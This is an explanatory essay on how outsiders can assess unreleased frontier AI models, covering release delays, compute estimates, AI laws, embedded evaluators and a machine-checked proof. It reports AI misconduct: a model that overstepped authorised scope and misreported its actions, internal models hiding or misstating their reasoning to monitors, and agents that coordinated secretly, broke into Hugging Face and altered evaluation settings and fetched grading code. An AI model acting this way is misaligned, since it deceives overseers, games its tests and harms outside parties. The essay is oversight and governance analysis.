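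GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor at staying within the scope a user had authorised and at reporting the actions it took, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*, adds that the model failed to follow instructions in internal tests and tried to deceive researchers. OpenAI had expected it to be a major improvement, especially at handling tasks without human help.

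The two failings make each other worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent oversteps its authority in 1% of tasks and admits this 90% of the time, leaving one hidden violation per 1,000 tasks. If it oversteps in 2% of tasks and admits this 80% of the time, there are four. The harm also grows as the agent works more independently, because a person who hands over a day's work relies on the agent's report to know what happened. The improvement OpenAI was hoping for would therefore have made these failings more serious.

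The case also shows that capability forecasts can't predict whether a model will become less honest about its actions. GPT-6.1 Astra was apparently more able than GPT-6 Astra, as a trend line would have predicted, but it was also less honest. OpenAI had planned an October launch, so it presumably didn't expect the regression. An outsider who extended OpenAI's rapid release schedule by a month would have wrongly predicted a launch, and no public benchmark could have revealed the regression in advance.

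OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the cancellation postponed its next frontier release by two months at most. Such a short delay suggests either that OpenAI could fix the behaviour quickly or that a successor was already far along.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had recently held back the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches, because its misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 three weeks earlier, so the pause presumably applies to stronger models. The unreleased models of September and November both score higher than Fable 5.2 on its index.

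Improving a classifier is hard because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose one request in 100,000 is a serious attempt to plan an attack. A classifier that catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 1% of everything else will flag about 1,000 harmless requests for each dangerous one it stops. Loosening the classifier annoys fewer customers but lets more attacks through, and each missed attack does more damage when the model is more capable. Anthropic accepted many false alarms in order to release Fable 5 sooner. It has chosen to wait with its newer models, which is more cautious, but it has not published the standard that the classifiers must meet.

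### Staff who want some models kept inside

People working on these models disagree about whether delaying a release is enough. Mills's interviewees in the Axios report of 24 November 2026 described colleagues who no longer believe some internal models can be released safely. They said rapid progress in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research had made these models difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

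Mills's sources repeatedly raised two technical worries: more capable models are better at reward hacking, including by getting round safety restrictions, and monitoring is becoming less reliable. Sources said that the most advanced internal models had hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it for their monitors. One researcher said that models smarter than people will be able to trick them, and that many current methods will then stop working.

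Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", because its responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of models. Past incidents support this. Unreleased models were behind some of the industry's worst, including the break-in at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and the incidents before OpenAI's September pause also involved models that were not on sale. A lab that stops selling its best model but runs thousands of agents on it internally prevents misuse by outsiders but few other harms.

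The reply does not settle whether such models should be released. Keeping a model internal helps a great deal if the main danger is misuse. Release also adds to the danger that a model acts against its developer's wishes, because it gives the model access to many more users, tools and systems. Some of Mills's sources favour a compromise in which labs keep their strongest models internal and offer outsiders specialised products for businesses, science or mathematics. The labs could then earn money from a model without giving the public open access to it, but the gap between internal and public models would widen, and outsiders would have even less evidence of what the labs have.

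Some of the report's sources feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. The report relies largely on unnamed people who were willing to tell a journalist about their fears, so it can't show how common these views are. Decisions that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in the months around the report show that both accepted some delay, but several of the delays lasted only weeks.

### Safety and the other reasons for waiting

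A lab that delays a model for safety may also have other reasons to do so. Anthropic lacked the capacity to include Fable 5 in subscriptions permanently, and a lab short of capacity loses less by holding back an even larger model than a lab with idle chips would. The same applies to training. If Anthropic starts a pretraining run six weeks late, it can use the chips for RL, experiments or serving customers in the meantime. None of this shows that capacity was the real motive, but it makes the safety decision easier.

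Even a purely self-interested lab would spend time securing its model weights, because theft could give a competitor the product of an expensive training run. It could also give criminals or a hostile state an unrestricted model. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, suspects that theft has become more tempting for Chinese developers because American labs have made it harder to copy their models by training on the models' answers. Better alignment also has commercial value, since few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did. Safety and product quality both counted against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra.

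Competition usually discourages labs from delaying a release. If the leading lab is two months ahead and pauses for three, the best available AI arrives only two months later, and a rival takes the lead. RogerDearnaley uses rough numbers to explain why Anthropic asks everyone to slow down but won't stop alone. A lab that gives itself an 80% chance of building powerful AI safely, and its rivals 60%, would expect to make the outcome worse by dropping out. The argument depends on the lab's opinion of itself, which is likely to be flattering, and assumes that rivals will continue regardless. Lifland rejects that assumption. The AI Futures Project wants the US to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown, resuming slowly only if the talks fail.

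OpenAI's finances are consistent with its claim that stopping was costly, but they don't prove it. Its annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, flat since September and almost a fifth below its own forecast for the quarter, according to reports summarised in Ghosts in the Machine's *OpenAI Stalls at $50BN, a Fifth Below Its Own Target* (2026). The stall began around the time of the pause and the cancellation, but the same reports also mention a weak debut for GPT-6.2, pressure from Anthropic and customers who raised their spending more slowly than expected. OpenAI might have missed its target even if it had trained without interruption and released GPT-6.1 Astra in October.

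Delays can also benefit a lab. Anthropic's shares, listed less than two weeks earlier, rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei published his essay, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it does not suggest that investors saw the delay as a serious loss. Amodei also describes a commercial benefit of caution. He writes that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that the companies they turned down become more interested in the practice when the recruits tell them why. He calls this a race to the top and considers it a good reason to set an example. The recruiting advantage can also offset part of what a lab loses by adopting a visible safety measure.

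Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but adds that it sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances can force its decisions in ways outsiders don't notice. The case for a safety motive is strongest where a lab gives up something it had clearly planned and names a reason that others could in principle check. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the most convincing case by that standard. OpenAI had a launch month and a more capable product, and a named official said the model had failed the company's standards. Anthropic's pause on general releases comes next, because Anthropic named the classifiers as the obstacle but didn't name a model or a launch date. The postponed pretraining run is the hardest to judge, since outsiders can't see what Anthropic would have done in November and December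 without the postponement.

Labs may also hold back a model because a government asks them to, and they may not be free to explain why. Ghosts in the Machine relays a New York Times report from early December 2026 that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. A lab that agreed might keep a model internal, or remove some of its abilities before release, even if its own view of the risks had not changed.

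## What outsiders can observe of an unreleased run

When a lab holds back a model without explaining why, outsiders can estimate how much compute the run used, look at what the law requires the lab to report, or rely on the few evaluators the lab gives access. Accidental disclosures occasionally reveal more than any of these sources.

### Estimating compute from chips and power

A large training run needs tens of thousands of chips in buildings too big to hide, so outsiders usually start with the hardware:

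training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Peak speed is the number of operations per second a chip can do under ideal conditions. Utilisation is the share of that speed a real run achieves, which is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to filling gaps in its database of models, gives 30–50% as typical for large runs. Its example is an image model that OpenAI trained for roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100, whose peak speed is 125 trillion operations per second. The total comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP at 30% utilisation, and would be 1.35 × 10^22 at 50%.

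OpenAI had published the chip-days for that model. For an unreleased run, an outsider may know only how much electricity the site can draw. An Nvidia H100 chip uses 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.82 for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other losses, for a total of about 1,376 watts per chip. A hypothetical 150-megawatt site could therefore run about 109,000 H100s. If all of them trained one model for 90 days at 40% of their peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, the run would use

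109,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP

Every input except the power is a guess. If utilisation is between 30% and 50%, the run lasts 60 to 120 days, and the lab uses between half and all of the chips, the answer ranges from 8 × 10^25 to 5.6 × 10^26, nearly a factor of seven. The H100 is also twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so if the lab used 8-bit, the top of the range would rise to 1.1 × 10^27.

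Epoch AI sorts its estimates into three grades, each with a margin meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. "Confident" estimates are within a factor of 3 either way, "likely" ones within a factor of 10 and "speculative" ones within a factor of 31. Its GPT-4 estimate is speculative because it rests on secondhand reports of the hardware and training time. Its GPT-5 estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP is also speculative, which gives a range of about 2 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^27 FLOP.

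Outsiders can infer even less about a single run from a company's total stock of chips. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute for research, training and answering users. If the world total was equivalent to about 20 million H100s, OpenAI's share was 2 to 3 million, and a run on 100,000 H100s would have used only 3–5% of that share.

Reported costs can help a little in estimating compute. According to a note relayed by Willison (2025), Anthropic said in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and was not a 10^26 FLOP model. On H100s, $40 million at $4 per chip-hour and 30% utilisation buys about 10^25 FLOP, while $80 million at $2 per chip-hour, with 50% utilisation and 8-bit numbers, buys about 1.4 × 10^26. Outsiders therefore learned more from the statement about FLOP than from the cost, since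 that statement ruled out the top of the range.

When hardware details are missing, Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. It fits curves to models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute typically needed for a given score. This method doesn't work for a model that nobody outside the lab has tested. It also assumes that the developer is about as efficient as the others in the sample, which turned out to be a poor assumption for Anthropic.

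### McCandlish's disclosure

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with under 10^26 FLOP, some with much less. McCandlish wrote that people generally overestimate how much compute the company's models need, and that some of the models under that threshold had advanced the frontier, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes the clarification that the figure includes RL and other later training as well as pretraining.

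McCandlish said "most", which leaves room for a few larger runs. Vladimir Nesov, who replied to backslashN, thinks Mythos and Fable probably took more than 10^26 and that the models below the line include several versions of Opus 4. Nesov had earlier put the initial training of those Opus models at 3 × 10^26 FLOP, partly by working out what size of model would fit Anthropic's prices and profit margins. After the disclosure he changed his assumptions. The 6ND formula, applied to both sets, shows how much difference that makes:

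| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Training compute (6ND) | 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP |

The model's size affects the estimate twice, because a larger model also trains on more tokens. Cutting the size by less than a third and halving the tokens per parameter together reduce the estimate to a quarter. Nesov could reconcile both versions with Anthropic's prices by assuming that the company uses its chips less efficiently when it serves customers, so he could not have determined from prices alone which version was right.

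The disclosure shows that a model's strength is weak evidence of the compute used to train it, not that the hardware formula is wrong. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs stay the same size. 凤凰网 reports Kaplan's stronger claim that a developer could stay at the frontier indefinitely without any single run above 10^26 FLOP. Kaplan adds that compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because labs use enormous amounts of it to run experiments and generate training data. Someone watching data centres could therefore learn that a lab is doing a lot of research without being able to tell which run will produce its next model.

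These figures also matter to proposals for international agreements on AI, many of which would rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. backslashN worries that smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to train a dangerous model. Nesov replies that this depends on which abilities are dangerous. He guesses that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods developed since then are about three times as efficient, so matching it would still take about 10^26 FLOP. But if methods kept improving threefold every year, matching it would take only about 10^25 FLOP two years later.

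### Laws that depend on compute

The European Union, California and New York all use training compute to decide which models need the closest attention. One large advantage of this over testing a model's abilities is that a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before the model exists, so the law can apply from the start. But the worked estimate above, 8 × 10^25 to 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP, spans the American threshold. A regulator with only satellite pictures and power figures could not tell whether the law covered that run and would have to rely on what the developer reported.

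The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure, or of learning that it will. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold. Most leading American labs have signed a voluntary code of practice on how to comply with the Act, though Meta refused.

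California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026 and sets the line at 10^26 FLOP, including RL and fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The main duties under the two laws start at different times:

| Stage | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
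| Planning and training | Notify the Commission; under the code, adopt a safety framework within four weeks of notifying | Publish and follow a safety framework, which must cover the security of unreleased weights |
| Internal use | Assess risks throughout the model's life, under the code | Send the state summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| Release | Give the Commission a report on the model's risks and safeguards; publish a summary of the training data | Publish a report on the model, including a summary of the risk assessments |
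| After an incident | Report serious incidents; under the code, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state legislature amended it in 2026 to follow California's law closely, with the same 10^26 threshold, but developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident. None of the three laws requires a lab to get approval before releasing a model.

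Much of what labs must disclose before release goes to officials and stays confidential. Labs' general frameworks are public, but the EU notification and California's summaries of internal use are not written for the public. From 2027, California will publish a yearly report that combines and anonymizes incident details. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will also affect AI governance elsewhere.

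It is unclear how much of a lab's internal work the EU's AI Act covers. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Its preamble also suggests that a model used purely for internal processes has not reached the market, as long as those processes are not essential to a product for others and don't affect people's rights. It is hard to say whether an AI agent that writes the code for a lab's next product meets those conditions. Formal investigations may soon clarify this. Reuters relayed a report on 4 December that the Commission, which can now fine developers, planned to open them into OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that escaped from tests and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the research exemption covers this kind of testing.

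McCandlish's figures show a gap in the American laws. SB 53 does not require a report when a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP goes on sale, however capable the model is. Anthropic publishes such reports anyway, but another company might not. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected that 10 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. Even if those counts are right, they may omit some of the strongest models.

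Anthropic called the 10^26 threshold a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, though he concedes that he can't see their figures. If he is right, the lower threshold would bring in more of Anthropic's models than of its rivals'. He also wants regulators to consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

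David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that the lower threshold would burden smaller developers and so help the richest labs. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he put the leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Judging by McCandlish's statement four days later, that figure was much too high for most of Anthropic's models. Sacks's concern about small companies is more persuasive, because chips get cheaper every year and a start-up will eventually be able to afford a run of 10^25 FLOP. A revenue test like California's would address much of this concern, but it would miss a small company that trained a dangerous model.

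### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing the agents' cybersecurity skills and had not told them to attack anyone outside the test. Hugging Face was not a customer and had not agreed to take part.

OpenAI let METR investigate afterwards. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. According to OpenAI, five agents also used other agents' work to run commands on the company's research computers, where they changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

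The break-in showed outsiders that the agents could coordinate on a large scale and would go well beyond their instructions to get a better score. No compute estimate or loss figure could have revealed this. But outsiders get such evidence only after the harm is done, and only if someone notices. They also can't tell how typical the behaviour is, because a lab may run thousands of tests in which nothing of the sort happens.

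According to IT之家, McCandlish said the incident fell outside the rules because they relied on the 10^26 threshold alone. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident may have been another obstacle. It includes a loss of control over a model only if that causes death or bodily injury, although a separate category covers models that deceive their developer to get round its controls. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable.

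Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the incident happened much earlier in development than the final version that outside testers have usually received, so testing shortly before release would have come too late. Apollo, a company that tests models for deception, gives two more reasons for looking inside the lab. Many risks depend on the lab's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Models can also recognise a test and behave differently, which makes results from a short visit hard to trust.

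### Why labs keep their runs secret

Labs have serious reasons not to publish everything about an unreleased run, the first of which is competition. McCandlish acknowledged that revealing Anthropic's compute would put the company at some disadvantage, as Pachocki had acknowledged about OpenAI when he published its losses. Even one number can help a rival. A lab that learns the frontier can be reached with under 10^26 FLOP knows that better methods exist, and may look for them instead of buying more chips.

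Secrecy also protects against theft and misuse. Someone planning to steal a model's weights could use details of where the lab keeps them and who can access them. A full account of the tests in which a model helped with a cyberattack or a biological weapon could show an attacker what to ask for. With a description of the classifiers' blind spots, the attacker could also word requests to avoid detection. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish some safety information because malicious actors could use it, or because it is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information".

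This case is strongest for methods and weaknesses in safeguards, and weaker for totals and dates. Nobody can build a weapon from the date on which Anthropic's staff first used a model, or from the model's score on a capability index. The two companies' recent disclosures suggest that they could have released at least some of these figures earlier without disaster. But the lab decides which reason applies, and outsiders can't check whether it left out a fact to protect the public or itself. Amodei acknowledged of Anthropic's long published reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Brittney Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

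### Access by invitation

A lab can avoid this problem by showing confidential material to a few people it trusts and letting them report their conclusions. Governments have had this kind of access since at least 2024, when the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested the second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The institutes checked the models' abilities in areas such as biology, cyberattacks and software development, but they had limited time and did not control the release.

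METR saw more in 2026, when it worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic on what the podcaster Robert Wiblin describes as the first systematic study of what new models could get away with inside the companies that built them. For one part, a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic to imagine being a malicious Claude and work out how it could start running copies of itself without getting caught. Testing a finished model through the public service could not have answered that question, because the answer depends on Anthropic's computers, permissions and monitoring.

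The lab still decides how much of this the public can read. METR disclosed in 2025 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report on GPT-5. Anthropic's redactions in METR's later assessment of the company left readers with the conclusion but little of the evidence. Readers still have some reason to trust the conclusion, since METR would damage its reputation by endorsing a claim it knew was false. But METR could have made a mistake that outsiders would have caught with the data.

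These arrangements also depend on staff who feel free to talk to the evaluators. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reported OpenAI's position that they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

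Nobody outside OpenAI can tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share. A company can reasonably limit what staff send to an outside organisation, even one it works with. But if employees can't tell what the limits are, they are likely to say less, and the evaluator may never learn what to ask about. SB 53 forbids retaliation against some safety staff who report a serious danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act, but it doesn't cover reports to an outside evaluator.

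### Embedded evaluators

Amodei's proposal would make such access permanent. In September 2026 he called on every frontier lab to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". These evaluators would check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. He compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this at once, and on 15 October it announced that it had started giving METR such access. It is also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

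An embedded evaluator would be able to learn much more about an unreleased run than outsiders can now. The evaluator could see when pretraining ended, which versions staff were using and what had gone wrong, without relying on a report written for the public. The evaluator could also test early versions of a model, at the stage when the Hugging Face break-in happened.

The comparison with banks is also the proposal's weak point, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Gyges (2026) answers no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* METR has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke, and Gyges thinks it has too few staff for the job. Gyges also doubts METR's independence, citing its disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares an office building with some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw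 under the standards that apply to accountants.

Some of this can be fixed. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators keep full editorial control and have no other significant business with the labs. It also asks each lab to admit several organisations and let them publish their disagreements. With several evaluators, a lab would find it harder to dismiss an unwelcome finding as one group's opinion. However, these conditions would not give anyone the power to stop a run, and few people both understand frontier models well enough to do this work and have no friends who build them.

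Access may also produce little if nobody has agreed what the evaluators should establish. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this point in its title. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests that a lab should state specific safety claims for evaluators to try to verify or refute. A lab might claim, for example, that its monitors cover every internal use of a model, and an evaluator could look for a use that they miss. The public would learn much more from that finding than from a general statement that the evaluators had good access. Apollo also warns that the evaluations may achieve little if they lack resources or the lab ignores them when it makes decisions. Apollo has an interest in the idea because it has been working to become an embedded evaluator.

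Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. OpenAI made its first attempt on 16 November, when it signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo Research, Goodfire and METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of partners but says the agreements don't provide the employee-level access that Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

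### Mandatory testing

A law could require labs to admit outside evaluators. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes regulating frontier models somewhat like aircraft. A qualified third party would have to test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government licenses and inspects. If the tests showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the model's release.

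If the results of mandatory tests were public, outsiders would learn that a model exists and whether it passed. But a lab could still use a model internally after its release was blocked, just as it can when it chooses not to sell one. In the November essay that announced Anthropic's pretraining delay, Amodei also proposed legislation that would require embedded evaluators as well as testing, and would limit how fast labs can let AI improve itself.

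The details have already caused a dispute. In October Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had given to a few congressional offices. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk with almost the same figures, but uses them to determine what a developer must assess and disclose. The threshold is much harder to meet as a condition for blocking a release, because the government would have to show in advance that a model could do that much harm. A model known to have broken into another company's systems would not necessarily meet it.

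*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to revise the bill after AI safety advocates said it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft put existing proposals into legal language and left out some of what the company wanted, partly because the ideas on pacing were so new. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied that a company circulates a bill to show what it is asking for, so a weak draft can become the starting point for negotiations.

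Sacks instead attacked the same draft as too broad, saying that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Both complaints can be true, because a bill with a low compute threshold and a high harm threshold can cover too many companies and still stop too few models.

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal records that it would never have published, so California's case against OpenAI may eventually reveal more about the model behind the Hugging Face break-in. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that a federal law should set a minimum standard that states can exceed in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect a company from being sued for the harm it causes. Mowshowitz agrees with both points but thinks the threat of lawsuits can't keep AI safe by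 itself.

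## How to weigh claims about an unreleased model

Until a court or regulator compels a lab to open its records, most of what outsiders hear about an unreleased model comes from people who chose to tell them. Outsiders can't try the model themselves, so they have to ask how much of each claim they could check without it. On that basis, the usual kinds of evidence rank as follows, from strongest to weakest:

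| Evidence | Real case | What an outsider can check | What an outsider must take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| An output that anyone can verify without the model | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | Whether the output is correct | How the lab got it |
| A score from an independent tester | OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI, December 2024 | The tester's method and record | Whether customers will get the same model |
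| A score from the lab | Anthropic's index score for its November 2026 model | Whether the lab's scores for public models look right | The tests and the set-up |
| Anonymous staff accounts | Fears about unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI, November 2026 | Whether later disclosures agree | Who the staff are and what they saw |
| An executive's prediction | Elon Musk on Grok 5, November 2026 | Nothing until the date passes | Everything |

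A claim near the bottom can still be true and important. The staff accounts, for example, are about whether labs can control their models, which we can't learn from a mathematical proof.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is the conjecture that all the important zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers lie on a single line. If true, it limits how far the count of primes can differ from its expected value. Maier notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (2026) that people announce proofs every year and almost all are wrong. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released one that he had found with an unreleased version of Claude. He published a four-page note instead of an ordinary paper, along with 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step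 of an argument.

The people who maintain Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) gives four grounds. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people had compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted every step.

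Anthropic could not have substituted an easier statement for the Riemann Hypothesis, because Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described the formal version 16 months earlier. This matters because a computer can correctly check a proof of the wrong theorem. According to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), about 38 of 290 machine-checked files that OpenAI released in October did not state the theorem that the matching paper claimed. A correct result may also not be new. In 2025 OpenAI claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the solutions were already in print.

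Outsiders could repeat the checks quickly. Andrew Sutherland of MIT had finished most of them within hours, and one independent checker took about 28 minutes (Sutherland 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate set of checks at the University of Waterloo and links to the scripts. Both mathematicians ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. That is a little awkward for a test of Anthropic's work, but the checkers are ordinary programs that give the same answer no matter who or what starts them.

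The proof is therefore correct, and it shows that an unreleased Claude model, an expert mathematician and some amount of computing could together solve a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for more than 150 years. AI must have written most of the code, since Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, estimates that 17 million lines is probably more Lean than people have ever written. This is strong evidence of the best the model can do with expert help, but much weaker evidence of how it usually performs or how well it does other kinds of work. Williams suggests that the ability might not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

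It is hard to judge how much Alpöge contributed. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him describing how he chose the general approach, which combined two ideas that had worked together in a simpler setting, and guided the work to a similar situation for the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude began to leave me in awe". His timeline of the advances behind the proof starts on 6 October with a result from OpenAI, so the model could also draw on a rival's work. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta Magazine report that contrasts Alpöge's months of guided work with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. A lesser theorem from a single prompt may be better evidence of what a model can do alone.

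Anthropic had disclosed more about an earlier attempt. In August it said that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis when asked, but had produced a partial result on how many of the zeros lie on the line, which Anthropic called an unintended by-product of the original request. Scientific American reported that Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work and used 60 copies of itself to vet its approaches, while the people involved did little more than tell it to "keep going". From these details, a reader can roughly judge how hard the model had to search and how little help it had.

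Alpöge did not disclose how much of Anthropic's computing he used for the November proof, as Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) pointed out that day. The amount matters to a forecaster. If the proof took $10,000 of computing, thousands of research groups could do similar work once they had the model, but if it took $50 million, only a few companies could, and not often.

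One number that Alpöge did give was wrong. He said he had released only code because a written version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Three days later he admitted that the figure was a joke and that the true length was about 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The theorem was unaffected, because nobody had relied on Alpöge's word for it. The length of the code also meant little, because by 25 November there was a version with 76,000 lines, less than 1% of the original, and Rubinstein's checks confirmed that too.

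### Hidden attempts

Outsiders also don't know how many other problems Anthropic had given its models. Suppose a model has an independent chance p of solving each hard problem, and a lab tries n of them. The chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt and the lab makes 500 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^500, or 99.3%. The lab would almost certainly have a success to announce, even though the model fails 99 times out of 100.

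| Chance of solving each problem | 1 problem tried | 50 tried | 500 tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 4.9% | 39.4% |
| 1% | 1% | 39.5% | 99.3% |
| 10% | 10% | 99.5% | Over 99.99% |

Suppose an outsider thinks a model is equally likely to have a success rate of 1% or 10%. If the lab names one problem in advance and the model solves it, the odds become ten to one in favour of the higher rate. If the lab tries 500 problems and reveals only that the model solved at least one, the odds stay almost exactly even, because a model with either rate would nearly always solve at least one. Reporting the number solved would show which rate is right, since a 1% model should solve about 5 of the 500 and a 10% model about 50.

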